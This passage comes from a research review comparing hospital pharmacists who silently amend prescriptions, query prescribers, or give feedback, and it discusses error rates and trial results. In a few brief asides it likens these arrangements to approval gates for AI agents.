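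The gap is large, but the two groups did different work under different conditions. Junior doctors wrote 84% of the doctors' items. They included newly qualified doctors, who regularly move between clinical areas, whereas the pharmacists had at least two years' experience and may have worked permanently in one specialty. The researchers didn't adjust for these differences, or for workload, shift work or the type of prescribing. If a pharmacist mostly re-enters medicines that a patient already takes, while a doctor with several sick patients waiting has to choose new treatments, their error rates are weak evidence of who would do better at the same task.

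The doctors' own results also suggest that inexperience wasn't the main cause of errors. Registrars made errors in 14.2% of their items, compared with 9.6% for junior doctors, who are less senior, and 5.8% for consultants. Perhaps registrars took on more difficult prescribing, though this can't be confirmed from the study. Pharmacists also identified the errors in both groups, everyone knew about the study, and the data collectors could choose which weekdays to cover.

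Three of the pharmacists' seven errors were ordinary slips: a wrong start date, a missing reason for an antibiotic, and a dose of 30 where the patient had been taking 130. The other four happened while a pharmacist was correcting a prescription that had the wrong formulation or dose. Each time, the pharmacist wrote a new prescription that matched what the patient took before admission but forgot to stop the old one, which left two active prescriptions for the same medicine.

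In all four cases the pharmacist had spotted the problem and knew the right answer, but carried out the correction incompletely and so replaced one fault with another. Turner and colleagues rated the duplications as minor, and the drugs were two inhalers, a stomach medicine and a laxative. The four cases don't give an error rate for corrections, because the study didn't record how many prescriptions pharmacists replaced successfully.

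### What happens when doctors can reverse the change?

If prescribers hear about every change, their reversals are another way to detect wrong corrections. In February 2012, a 230-bed community hospital near Princeton, New Jersey, adopted a single policy that let pharmacists make eight broad kinds of change. *Optimizing Inpatient Pharmacotherapy Using a Single Clinical Policy Streamlining Pharmacy Protocols* describes the policy's first year. Earlier programmes had applied only to specific drugs or conditions. Under the new policy, pharmacists could, for example, adjust any drug's dose to suit the patient's kidney function, switch to a more suitable formulation, or order laboratory tests to monitor treatment.

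The policy gave pharmacists standing permission to change orders but required them to disclose each change afterward. They had to email the doctor in charge of the patient, the doctor who had written the order if that was someone else, and a pharmacist who audited the changes. The message was designed to interrupt the doctors and make them acknowledge it.

Pharmacists reported 145 interventions during the year, a third of them at night. Of these, 57 were kidney-related dose changes and 31 were changes of formulation. Prescribers accepted all but one, in which a pharmacist had switched a thyroid medicine from an intravenous to an oral form. The patient had been taking other drugs by mouth but refused all of them that day, so the hospital switched everything back. The researchers considered the pharmacist's original decision correct.

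The 99.3% acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the pharmacists were right than it seems. The researchers counted a change as accepted if the doctor didn't alter it within 24 hours, or altered it for an unrelated clinical reason, so a doctor who simply clicked past the email would count as accepting it. The hospital had also chosen the eight kinds of change partly because doctors already routinely agreed to them over the phone. Pharmacists were encouraged to call if anything was ambiguous, so the doubtful cases, where a wrong correction was most likely, would often have become queries and been left out of the count.

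The 145 cases are also surprisingly few, at fewer than three a week across the hospital. The English pharmacists made 131 independent corrections a week on just a handful of wards. The two studies counted different things, but under-reporting probably explains some of the gap. Some of the Princeton pharmacists said they hadn't sent the email because they had already told the doctor in person. The researchers also excluded four interventions because the emails lacked necessary details.

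After the study, 14 of the 22 pharmacists answered a survey, and 10 of those 14 wanted to drop the email. According to the Princeton report, their main reason was that dropping it would fit with doctors' comments about the notifications they already received. Other policies at the hospital required only a note in the order itself. Dropping the email would have given doctors less chance to catch a wrong correction, and researchers would have lost their way of finding the cases.

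### A study that measures both sides

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Work effort, readability and quality of pharmacy transcription of patient directions*, come closest to measuring all three kinds of error. They studied the directions on medicine labels at an American mail-order pharmacy. Prescribers send these as free text, often full of abbreviations, and pharmacy staff rewrite them for patients, changing "1 p.o. q. day" to "take 1 tablet by mouth every day", for example. Staff edited 83.8% of 529,990 directions.

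Two researchers independently compared a random sample of 966 directions before and after editing. Their checklist covered, among other things, whether the text included a dose and a frequency and avoided medical jargon. Before editing, 497 directions had at least one flaw. Staff fixed every flaw in 395 of these (79.5%) and introduced flaws into 7 of the 469 that had none (about 1.5%).

Staff introduced 34 new flaws in total. At least seven were in directions that had been correct, so up to 27 were in directions that were already flawed. In some of those, staff may have fixed one flaw and created another, but the published totals don't separate these from cases where the old flaw remained.

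Unlike in the hospital studies, outsiders made a before-and-after comparison in this study, but it concerns wording more than clinical judgement. A label could meet the checklist with a clear "twice a day" even if the doctor had ordered one dose a day. Some of the staff were also not pharmacists.

For replacements that require clinical knowledge, the best figures here are for doctors. *Effect of therapeutic interchange on medication reconciliation during hospitalization and upon discharge* (Wang, Fogerty and Horwitz, 2017) studied older patients admitted to a hospital that didn't stock their usual medicines. The computer warned the doctor that a drug was unavailable but didn't give the equivalent dose of an alternative. Doctors replaced 244 drugs with others of the same class, and the researchers suspected a conversion error in 78 of them (32%). Most involved statins, which lower cholesterol.

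The replacements also caused problems at discharge, when the researchers suspected unintended discrepancies in 11.5% of the drugs that doctors had replaced, compared with 4.2% of the others. Patients often went home with the hospital's substitute for no clear reason, presumably because nobody had switched them back to the original. This result doesn't measure pharmacists' accuracy, but it shows that even when the decision to replace something is reasonable, people can make errors in choosing the replacement and keeping track of it.

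The table sets out how far each study measures the three kinds of error.

| Study | Missing a fault | Changing a correct order | Replacing one fault with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Qader and colleagues | A small check of untouched orders found none | Not measured | Not measured |
| London study | Not measured | Not measured; counts errors in orders pharmacists wrote | Not measured |
| Turner and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Four cases, but no rate |
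| Princeton report | Not measured | Visible only if the doctor reversed the change | Visible only if the doctor reversed the change |
| Zheng and colleagues | 102 of 497 flawed directions still had a flaw | 7 of 469 sound directions | Up to 27 new flaws in directions that already had one |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | 78 suspected errors in 244 replacements, all by doctors | Not separated from the previous column |

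A checker's error rate matters more when the original orders are good. The mail-order staff repaired 395 directions and spoiled 7, but more than half of the directions they received were flawed. If only 1% of 10,000 directions were flawed, staff with the same success rates would repair about 79 of the 100 flawed ones and spoil about 148 of the 9,900 sound ones. If every flaw matters equally, editing does more harm than good once fewer than about 1.8% of the originals are flawed. However, the mail-order staff edited almost everything, and a checker who changed only orders that looked wrong would probably spoil fewer good ones.

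## How well does asking the prescriber work, and what does it cost?

In recent studies of asking the prescriber, staff corrected anywhere from under a quarter to 94% of the problems that a pharmacist or a computer had raised. Much of this variation seems to depend on how the question reached the doctor and who had the authority to make the change. Asking also takes up staff time, and in one randomised trial an alert that blocked orders until doctors responded delayed treatment that four patients needed.

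### From 94% to 23%

The highest figure comes from Erasmus MC, a 1,125-bed teaching hospital in Rotterdam. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* (Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues, 2025) examined prescribing there in June 2021. The hospital's software flags problems such as high doses, duplicate drugs and interactions. Pharmacy technicians handle most alerts by protocol and hold the unclear ones for a pharmacist. The technicians held 1,914 of 145,574 new or altered prescriptions, and the researchers found 448 errors among those held. They could follow 417 of the errors to an outcome, and staff resolved 392 of these (94.0%) within 24 hours. The rate was similar whether the pharmacist specialised in that ward's patients (94.4%) or was standing in for someone who did (91.9%).

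The 94% isn't a success rate for queries, though, because it includes some errors corrected without one. Prescribers corrected 219 of the errors, pharmacists 116 and technicians 57. Pharmacists could correct an order with the prescriber's approval, or without asking if a local agreement allowed it, and the published figures don't separate the two. In 66 of the resolved cases no pharmacist took part, sometimes because the prescriber fixed the order before the pharmacist could call. The hospital combines queries with standing permissions, so its results can't show how well either works alone.

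Doctors at a South African hospital acted on far less of the advice they received. *Clinical pharmacists and drug-related problem management in a South African hospital* (Luvhimbi, Skosana and colleagues, 2026) covers five months in 2024 in the internal medicine wards, where a clinical pharmacist reviewed patients' files every day and raised problems with the staff, in person or in the notes. Doctors accepted 41 of 181 recommendations (22.7%). They agreed to stop a drug about half the time (17 of 33), but added a missing drug in only 13 of 58 cases and adjusted a dose in 1 of 10. The missing drugs were often treatments for HIV or tuberculosis, so ignoring a good recommendation could do serious harm.

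The doctors acted on none of the 33 requests to add missing prescription details, such as a start date, a dose or the time between doses. In Rotterdam, the resolution rate was also lowest for administrative errors, such as a dose field that contradicted the free text beside it, although staff still resolved 11 of those 14. Doctors may see such requests as paperwork. A pharmacist could often fill in a start date safely, but perhaps only the prescriber can supply a missing dose.

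### A message that recipients could reasonably ignore

A low response rate is less worrying if the prescriber had good reason to leave the order alone. A randomised trial at Michigan Medicine, reported in *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can happen. It concerned a group of blood thinners whose correct dose depends partly on age, weight and kidney function, so a prescription that was right when written can become wrong later. Each morning, software looked for patients whose new data put their prescription outside the official instructions and sent a message to an inbox, without interrupting anyone. The researchers randomly assigned prescribers either to receive these messages themselves or to have a specialist pharmacist receive them.

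The trial's analysis included 388 messages. Within seven days, 26% of those sent to prescribers and 21% of those sent to pharmacists had led to a change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial compared asking the prescriber directly with asking through a pharmacist. It didn't test asking against acting, because pharmacists at Michigan Medicine can't prescribe on their own, so a pharmacist who agreed with a message still had to get the prescriber to act.

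In 64% of cases the patient's age, weight or kidney function was close to a cut-off. If a patient's weight is near the limit, a dose that is wrong today may be right next week, so a doctor might sensibly leave it alone. Pharmacists seem to have taken this into account, since their messages led to changes in 17% of the borderline cases and 28% of the clearer ones. Borderline cases explain only part of the low response, because prescribers changed just 25% of the clearer cases. The hospital had also been looking for unsuitable prescriptions for three years before the trial, which may have left mainly the difficult ones.

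The researchers judged 88 of the 90 changes people made to be clinically appropriate. In the other two cases, the patients had stopped the medicine themselves. Software that applied the official instructions automatically would also have changed the other 298 prescriptions, but nobody knows how many of those changes would have been improvements.

### Why do the rates differ so widely?

How a question reaches the doctor probably matters a great deal. Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital*, analysed 34,506 messages that pharmacists attached to electronic prescriptions in Birmingham, England, during 2012. Each message appeared as a small "R" beside the drug, wasn't addressed to anyone in particular, and could be left unopened. Of 9,991 requests whose outcome the researchers could trace, 35.8% led to the change the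 pharmacist wanted, and only about 20% did so within a day. In Rotterdam, where ward pharmacists know the doctors, join their rounds and can make some corrections themselves, 94% of the errors were corrected within a day.

Spoken requests tend to work better than written ones. Luvhimbi and colleagues found this in South Africa. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* (Obed-Arthur, Lim and Dunsmure, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the same pattern at a Taiwanese hospital, where doctors accepted 65% of pharmacists' written suggestions and, later, 89% of those made face to face. These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of speech, because pharmacists often write when they can't find the doctor, and a doctor who is hard to find may also be slow to act.

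The Birmingham data suggest that trust and timing also matter. The most senior pharmacists had about 38% higher odds of getting the change they asked for than the most junior, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Successful requests took a median of 37 hours when sent at a weekend and 20 hours when sent on a Monday. More worryingly, the odds of action were about 15% lower for high-risk medicines. Perhaps doctors had deliberately chosen unusual doses of those drugs more often, but the records can't confirm that.

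The studies also count different things as success:

| Study | How the problem was raised | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkes and colleagues | Alerts, then pharmacists in person or by phone; staff could fix some orders themselves | Error resolved within 24 hours | 94.0% of 417 errors |
| Pontefract and colleagues | Pharmacist's message attached to the prescription | Prescription changed as requested, at any time | 35.8% of 9,991 requests |
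| Barnes and colleagues | Automatic message to the prescriber or a pharmacist | Any change within seven days | 26% (prescriber) and 21% (pharmacist) |
| Luvhimbi and colleagues | Pharmacist's advice, spoken or in the notes | Doctor accepted the recommendation | 22.7% of 181 recommendations |

The messages in Birmingham and Michigan also differed from a gate's query because the prescription stayed in force while the message waited, so an unanswered question left any error in place. A gate holds the action until it gets an answer, so if nobody replies about the backups, no files are deleted, but the disk stays full.

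### What happened when pharmacists could no longer amend orders

Some of the Birmingham messages replaced changes that pharmacists used to make with a pen. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports on four focus groups held in 2014 and 2015 with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors. Three groups met at the Birmingham hospital and the fourth at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, which had moved its wards to electronic prescribing within the previous year and had no way to attach a message to a prescription.

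On paper charts, pharmacists had routinely "fine tuned" orders, for example by adding a missing time of day or writing "MR" for a modified-release tablet. They wrote in a different colour or in a reserved space so doctors could see the additions. The electronic systems allowed only pharmacists qualified to prescribe to make these changes, so the others had to ask a doctor for each small correction. One Birmingham pharmacist thought they were "making more interventions than we would if it was a paper chart". Doctors at both hospitals said pharmacists should be able to amend prescriptions.

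Electronic prescribing can let pharmacists correct orders themselves. At the hospital in north-west England where pharmacists dealt with 83.2% of faulty discharge orders without consulting a doctor, they made the changes on a computer. But restoring the freedom pharmacists had on paper might not be simple. Professional standards call for pharmacists to "intervene with prescribers", and Pontefract and colleagues ask whether some of the amendments on paper had gone beyond the pharmacist's role.

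The software also introduced new errors for pharmacists to ask about. When a doctor selected a drug, it suggested a standard dose, which doctors sometimes accepted even though the patient took a different one. One doctor estimated that 30–40% of pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the default. Doctors also picked the wrong inhaler because it came first in an alphabetical menu. Pharmacists described a heavier load of queries, but the study didn't count queries before and after the change.

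A doctor who received a query often couldn't tell whether the original order was a mistake, because another team might have changed the drug earlier in the patient's stay without recording why. One doctor described searching the notes, finding no explanation and deciding, "I'll change it on the assumption that it was mis-prescribed". In such a case the query achieves little more than if the pharmacist had amended the order directly, because the doctor follows the pharmacist's guess without finding out whether the first doctor had a good reason. The record may look more reassuring than it should, because it shows that a doctor made the change.

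Doctors covering nights and weekends tended not to act on queries. One gave the example of a patient who had been taking 10 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, but whose new order was for 5 mg. The doctor wouldn't change it because "There might be a very good reason for it". Others thought someone who knew the patient should handle such requests, and they were already busy with acutely ill patients. This caution avoids overruling a deliberate decision, but leaves a real mistake in place until the regular team returns.

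In both situations, the person answering didn't know what the prescriber had intended. An agent queried mid-run usually still has its instructions in the conversation, so it should be better able to answer. This advantage could disappear if another agent takes over the task or the software trims the conversation to save space.

The Birmingham system made the problem worse because doctors couldn't reply to a message with their reasons. Some recorded explanations through a different messaging function, and one wanted a "timeline" showing what had happened to each drug. In London, pharmacists discussed every request with a doctor in person, then made the change together or checked later that the doctor had made it. This allows more discussion, but the London group included only two doctors and five pharmacists, too few to show much about how well the arrangement worked.

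Written messages had advantages too. A doctor who heard three spoken requests on a ward round might forget one, or be unsure whether the pharmacist had said 15 mg or 50 mg. Other pharmacists could also see an outstanding message and follow it up if the patient moved to another ward.

### Acting and asking in antibiotic treatment

Some hospitals, including Stony Brook, let pharmacists switch stable patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, a change that elsewhere requires a doctor's agreement. Doctors are often slow to make the switch themselves.

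Kuti and colleagues (2002) observed 49 patients under ordinary care at an American hospital, then 82 under a programme in which pharmacists switched patients who met set criteria from intravenous levofloxacin, an antibiotic, to tablets without a doctor's approval. Patients became eligible on day 2 in both periods, but on average they switched on day 7 under ordinary care and day 3 under the programme. According to Obed-Arthur and colleagues, doctors overrode 8% of the pharmacists' switches, mainly because of complicated infections or concerns about absorption. Two patients (2.4%) went back to intravenous treatment because of complications unrelated to the infection.

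The overrides show that doctors could find out about the switches and had a chance to catch unsuitable ones, so this wasn't silent rewriting. The override rate also looks low compared with the refusal rate when pharmacists asked first. At a Chinese hospital in the same review, doctors rejected 22% of pharmacists' recommendations, and 62% of those rejections were due to a preference for longer intravenous treatment. Doctors may refuse a proposal more readily than they reverse a change already made, but the hospitals and patients differed, so the gap could have other causes. The four days saved were measured against ordinary care, and a programme of prompt queries might also have saved some of them.

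The review's figures warrant some caution because its text and summary table differ on how much the Chinese programme shortened treatment and how much the Taiwanese one shortened hospital stays.

Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Pharmacoeconomic considerations associated with the use of intravenous-to-oral moxifloxacin*, come closer to comparing acting with asking. They enrolled 251 pneumonia patients in the first three months of 2001, 2002 and 2004. In 2001, patients received two intravenous antibiotics, and pharmacists had no special role in switching them to tablets. In 2002, patients received the same drugs, but pharmacists advised doctors when to switch. In 2004, patients received a different antibiotic, moxifloxacin, and pharmacists switched them to its tablet form automatically.

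Switching was fastest in 2004, and antibiotics cost $110 less per patient. More patients had improved by the third day, but the three groups did equally well by the seventh and spent about the same time in hospital. The drug changed along with the pharmacist's role, so we can't tell from the study which made the difference. Moxifloxacin comes in intravenous and oral forms, so the pharmacist only had to change how the patient took it, whereas switching from the older combination could mean choosing a different drug. Obed-Arthur and colleagues describe the study as comparing three pharmacy models and don't mention the change of drug.

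Vancouver General Hospital had long encouraged doctors to move patients from intravenous ciprofloxacin to tablets, and in November 2003 it let pharmacists write the new order themselves. In samples of 100 courses of treatment from before and after the change, the share of intravenous doses that went to patients who could have taken tablets fell from 47% to 36%. But the number of courses in which patients switched didn't rise (27 before, 23 after), and according to the charts, pharmacists were responsible for only three or four switches in each period. The hospital was also trying to cut costs at the time, so letting pharmacists write the order may have had little to do with the improvement.

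### Interruptions and delay

In a three-week sample from the Michigan trial, pharmacists spent an average of 7.9 minutes on each message, with a range of 3 to 20. This doesn't include the prescriber's time. When a message led to a change, the median wait was two days, though a message about a long-term medicine can wait longer than one about a patient who needs a dose tonight.

Pharmacists in Birmingham and London tried to limit the burden on doctors by saving minor requests for the end of the day. Pontefract and colleagues cite research suggesting that interruptions can strain a doctor's working memory and shorten the time spent on a task. But they didn't measure whether doctors made more prescribing errors after an interruption, either in their focus groups or in their earlier analysis of messages, so the effect on errors remains uncertain here. Avoiding interruptions can also make doctors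 less likely to change a prescription. Barnes and colleagues cite a study of drug interaction alerts in which doctors changed 18.6% of prescriptions when the alert interrupted them and 8.4% when it didn't.

The clearest evidence of harm from a forceful query comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The trial tested warnings about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, because taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. Doctors see so many warnings that they start to ignore them, as people who approve an agent's actions may also do, so the researchers tested a warning that was harder to dismiss. When a clinician in the test group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. The clinician had to call the pharmacy to go ahead, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE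 alerts do more harm than good*.

The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians. After 57.2% of alerts in the test group, the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. According to Penn Medicine, the control was the hospitals' existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. HCPLive instead describes the control as an on-screen warning that doctors could easily override. If Penn Medicine is right, the trial compared a more ordinary clarification by a pharmacist with a query that held the order.

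The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the test group had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, some for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

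The main measure didn't separate doctors who avoided a dangerous combination from doctors who gave up on a treatment the patient needed. Some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs. Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received them together. The trial doesn't show that silent correction would have been safer. If a pharmacist had cancelled one of the drugs without telling anyone, those four patients could have waited just as long, and their doctors would have had less reason to check.

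Serious harm from alerts seems uncommon, at least in published studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia delays, it notes one study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart operations. Infections may have risen there because doctors followed the alert.

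## Do prescribers learn from corrections nobody tells them about?

Hospital doctors are often unaware of their prescribing errors because a pharmacist or a colleague on another shift has already fixed them. Studies of telling doctors about their errors have had mixed results. Errors fell most clearly when someone sat down with doctors and went through a batch of recent mistakes. Pointing out one error at a time seems to have done much less.

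### Errors that doctors never hear about

For *A Technological Innovation to Reduce Prescribing Errors Based on Implementation Intentions* (2017), Keyworth, Hart and colleagues interviewed 15 junior doctors at two hospitals in Greater Manchester. One said that the pharmacist sometimes "just corrects them, or someone else corrects them without telling me", and expected to repeat those mistakes. Another pointed out that a doctor may prescribe a sleeping tablet for a patient on an unfamiliar ward and never see that patient again. Unless somebody gets in touch, the doctor cannot find out that the prescription was wrong.

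*Learning from electronic prescribing errors* (Chu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in a 2018 survey of junior doctors at three English hospitals. Of the 25 who replied, 17 said they didn't always hear about their errors, 22 wanted to know about every error, and 19 wanted to know about minor ones too. Only 28% of the doctors invited took part, and those who cared about feedback were probably more likely to reply. In later interviews and a focus group, doctors doubted they would have time to deal with every minor error.

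Neither study measured how many corrections go unmentioned, and the English study of discharge orders didn't record this either.

A pharmacist can query an order and get it corrected without the doctor who wrote it learning of the error. *Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors* (Reynolds, Jheeta and colleagues, 2016) describes London hospitals where doctors wrote inpatient orders by hand and where researchers had earlier been able to trace only about 10% of orders to a named prescriber. If pharmacists couldn't identify or reach the prescriber, they asked any available doctor to fix the error. A gate can usually avoid this problem, because a call can normally be traced to the agent that proposed it.

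Even when a correction reaches the doctor who made the error, the doctor may not remember it. One of the Manchester doctors said of minor errors that a pharmacist had pointed out, "you fix it and you forget about it", and couldn't recall an example.

### Do doctors rely on someone else to catch their mistakes?

If doctors expect someone to correct their errors, they may take less care. *Perspectives of healthcare professionals in Qatar on causes of medication errors* (Stewart, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on nine focus groups with 54 nurses, pharmacists and doctors. One pharmacist said that most doctors made errors and then waited "for the pharmacist to correct it". The researchers concluded that relying on pharmacists had made some doctors complacent.

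This is one pharmacist's view of doctors, though, and the study didn't measure how carefully anyone prescribed. The pharmacist also blamed errors on doctors' heavy workloads. An overworked doctor who leaves some checking to the pharmacist may be making a reasonable choice about where to spend time, even if more mistakes get through.

Doctors can also come to rely on a pharmacist who asks questions. Addison and Taylor (2023), in *The pharmacist as safety net*, interviewed 16 family doctors in New Zealand, and all but one described pharmacists contacting them about possible mistakes. Typically, the pharmacist asked whether the doctor had meant to prescribe a particular dose. The doctors valued these calls, partly because a 15-minute appointment leaves little time for checking. One doctor had heard from only one especially conscientious pharmacist and felt that sending prescriptions to most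 other pharmacies was a "one way street". Because they didn't respond, she could only hope that patients were getting what she had intended.

The interviews suggest that doctors would still rely on the checker if queries replaced amendments. They don't show whether queries make doctors more or less careful than silent corrections do.

Relying on a colleague is riskier when that colleague doesn't know what the prescriber wanted. Bonella, Alves and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 junior doctors for *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*. Some had left out instructions for preparing a drug because they trusted the nurses to know them. In one case, the nurses didn't know how to give erythropoietin, which stimulates red blood cell production. The prescriber had gone home, the doctor on duty didn't know either, and the patient missed a day's treatment.

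### What happened when pharmacists told doctors more

A pharmacist can tell a doctor about a single error, show the doctor a pattern across many prescriptions, or discuss why errors happen and how to avoid them. Researchers call all of these "feedback", and most studies combine at least two.

The London project mainly tried to make sure doctors heard about individual errors. In August 2013, one of two teaching hospitals gave its first-year doctors name stamps so pharmacists could identify them. Pharmacists received advice on how to tell a doctor about an error promptly, without blame and with a possible solution. The doctors also received an email every two weeks about one common or serious error. That hospital had about 30 first-year doctors, and the comparison hospital had about 45.

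Names then appeared on 52% of the first-year doctors' orders, but error rates didn't fall. Pharmacists found errors in 14.8% of sampled orders before the project began and 15.4% afterwards, while the rate at the comparison hospital rose from 12.7% to 15.5%. After allowing for earlier trends, Reynolds and colleagues estimated a small benefit that could easily have been due to chance.

This is weak evidence against telling doctors about their errors, because the project may not have increased feedback much. Pharmacists still couldn't identify the prescriber for about half the orders, and only around half the pharmacists attended a training session. Nobody measured how many errors led to a conversation. Doctors rated their feedback at about 6.2 out of 8 both before the project and nine months into it, although these were different groups. The new doctors also started work just as the project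 began, which made any effect harder to detect.

Pharmacists may also have softened their feedback. They told the researchers they disliked the word "error" and preferred "mistake" or "incorrect", and they seemed protective of their relationships with the doctors. The doctors were positive about feedback. One said that anyone on the team could correct the prescription, "but I'd like to know personally that I'd made a mistake".

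### Showing prescribers a pattern

In *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system*, Lim, Singh HSS and colleagues (2018) randomised ten health districts with 51 government clinics in the Malaysian state of Perak. The trial added regular statistics to the usual reports of individual errors. Each month, pharmacists reviewed 20 handwritten prescriptions from each available prescriber.

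In one group of districts, prescribers received league tables comparing the error rates of districts, clinics and individuals, and a letter rating their own performance from "excellent" to "poor". A second group received only the league tables, and a third received neither. After four months, all three groups received both. Pharmacists continued to tell prescribers about individual errors throughout.

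In the group that had both forms of feedback from the start, the share of prescriptions with at least one error fell from an average of 40.7% in the first four months to 28.4% in the next four. In the league-table group, it fell from 57.9% to 44.8%. In the third group, it barely changed, from 41.1% to 39.3%.

Lim and colleagues concluded that the letters and league tables were effective. But the third group also received them during the second four months and hardly improved. The feedback may need longer to work, since errors in the first group fell gradually. The groups may also have differed from the start, which is quite likely with only ten districts to randomise. The researchers also sent summaries to the officer in charge of each district, so some prescribers may have taken more care because a manager could see the results.

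Wider research suggests that such feedback usually has small benefits. The review *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* cites a typical improvement of 2.7% in how often clinicians follow the recommended practice, with the middle half of results between 0% and 8.6%. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce care of little value to patients. It found a slight reduction, but the evidence was of low certainty and compatible with no effect.

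The Malaysian programme also took a lot of work to run. The researchers had planned a third phase in which pharmacists would run it themselves, but dropped that phase because the pharmacists thought they couldn't cope with the extra work.

### Discussing the errors

Two Australian studies added discussion of prescribing errors, and errors fell in both. In 2014, Gursanscky, Young and colleagues randomised four general medical units at a Melbourne hospital, each with four junior doctors (*Benefit of targeted, pharmacist-led education for junior doctors*). In one unit, a pharmacist met the doctors for ten minutes three times a week over four weeks. The pharmacist went through common and serious errors from the previous day or two, without naming who made them, and explained why they were unsafe and how to write the orders correctly. Doctors in a second unit took an online course of about an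 hour, and the other two units received no extra training.

In the unit that met the pharmacist, errors fell from 58 to 37 per 100 orders. They rose from 58 to 63 in the online-course unit and from 49 to 59 in the units with no training. These increases happened even though pharmacists in all four units kept marking errors on the charts in purple ink, where doctors could see them. The study didn't record how often doctors read the marks.

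Only four doctors attended the pharmacist's sessions, so one unusually careful or careless prescriber could have changed the results a lot. About 90% of the errors at the start were minor. More serious errors fell from 6.5 to 4.8 per 100 orders in the pharmacist's unit, but this could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from doctors filling in the charts more completely. Missing or wrong entries in the general parts of the chart fell from 15.7 to 5.2 per 100 orders, while errors in the "order correctness" category stayed at about 14. The sessions probably taught doctors how to fill in the charts, but there is little sign that they improved treatment decisions.

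The larger Australian study, *Can a novel constructivist theory-informed feedback intervention reduce prescribing errors?* (Coombes, Donovan and colleagues, 2023), followed 88 first-year doctors at two Queensland hospitals in 2016 and 2017. A research pharmacist checked about 30 orders from each doctor during the first three weeks of a hospital placement. Each doctor then spent 30 to 45 minutes one-on-one with a senior pharmacist or a specialist in drug treatment. They compared the results with the doctor's own assessment, looked at copies of the doctor's charts and agreed on a plan for improvement. About a month later, the research pharmacist checked about 30 more orders from each doctor.

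The median doctor made 0.48 errors per order before the discussion and 0.30 afterwards, a 38% reduction. Across all orders, the rate fell from 58 to 41 errors per 100, or about 29%. The study had no control group, so doctors may have improved partly because they were getting used to the ward or knew someone was checking their charts.

Coombes and colleagues repeated the programme with five successive groups over a year. Each group began with a similar error rate, even though the later groups had already worked for months in other departments, where pharmacists corrected their orders. Ordinary experience and correction therefore don't seem to have taught them much that carried over to the new placement. Doctors might still learn a ward's particular drugs and routines, then make more errors again when they move.

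### Which kind of feedback made the difference?

The table separates what doctors heard about individual errors from what they learned about patterns and what they discussed.

| Study | Individual errors | Pattern of errors | Discussion | Did errors fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and colleagues | Pharmacists encouraged to tell the author | General tips by email | Possible solutions, if pharmacists followed the advice | No clear fall |
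| Lim and colleagues | Reported as usual | Monthly league tables, with or without a letter | None | In two groups, but hardly in the third after it received the same feedback |
| Gursanscky and colleagues | Marked on charts as usual | The unit's common errors | Ten minutes, three times a week | Yes, but mostly minor errors |
| Coombes and colleagues | Examples from the doctor's own charts | The doctor's own results | One session of 30–45 minutes | Yes, but with no control group |

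The studies offer no good evidence that telling prescribers about errors one at a time reduces future errors. Showing them a pattern of errors may help somewhat. Combining a pattern with discussion had the most promising results, but neither Australian study tested discussion alone, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Coombes and colleagues describe the London project as one-way telling, in contrast to their own approach. That is a little unfair, because the London pharmacists were also instructed to discuss possible solutions. The bigger difference may be that the Queensland doctors had a planned meeting with their own charts in front of them, while a London doctor might have spoken only briefly with a pharmacist on a busy ward.

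How people present the results probably matters too. Some of the doctors interviewed by Chu and colleagues found error rates useful, but others worried about being judged. One compared an error rate to an exam percentage and said, "you can't learn from it". The doctors generally preferred examples of real cases.

All of these studies added feedback to usual practice, which already included some mixture of corrections and queries. None assigned prescribers either to pharmacists who silently amend orders or to pharmacists who always ask, and then compared the prescribers' later errors. Without such a trial, we can't say how much less prescribers learn when pharmacists amend orders silently.

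The loss may be smaller than it appears if a single query teaches little. A pharmacist could also amend orders immediately, keep a list and go through it with the doctor a few weeks later. The amendments would no longer be silent, but the doctor would get the kind of discussion that worked best in these studies without having to answer a call about each order. A few weeks may be too long, though, because doctors told Chu and colleagues that they needed to hear about an error within a week or two to remember the patient and what they had been thinking.

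### Errors that feedback may not cure

Many errors happen when a doctor knows the right answer but is in a hurry or selects the wrong item on a screen. The Brazilian doctors described 105 errors to Bonella and colleagues, and the most common were slips, in which someone means to do one thing and does another. One doctor chose the wrong drug because nitroglycerin and nitroprusside have similar names and sit close together in an alphabetical menu. When explaining errors, the doctors mentioned the electronic prescribing system 29 times, heavy workloads 21 times, time pressure 16 times and lack of knowledge 13 times. These figures come from what doctors remembered and chose to tell a hospital pharmacist, so they can't show the true share of errors due to each cause.

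The software let doctors copy the previous day's prescriptions, but only until 11 a.m., so busy doctors copied them before seeing their patients. They intended to update the prescriptions later but sometimes didn't. Telling a doctor that one of these prescriptions was wrong wouldn't give them more time to check the next thirty.

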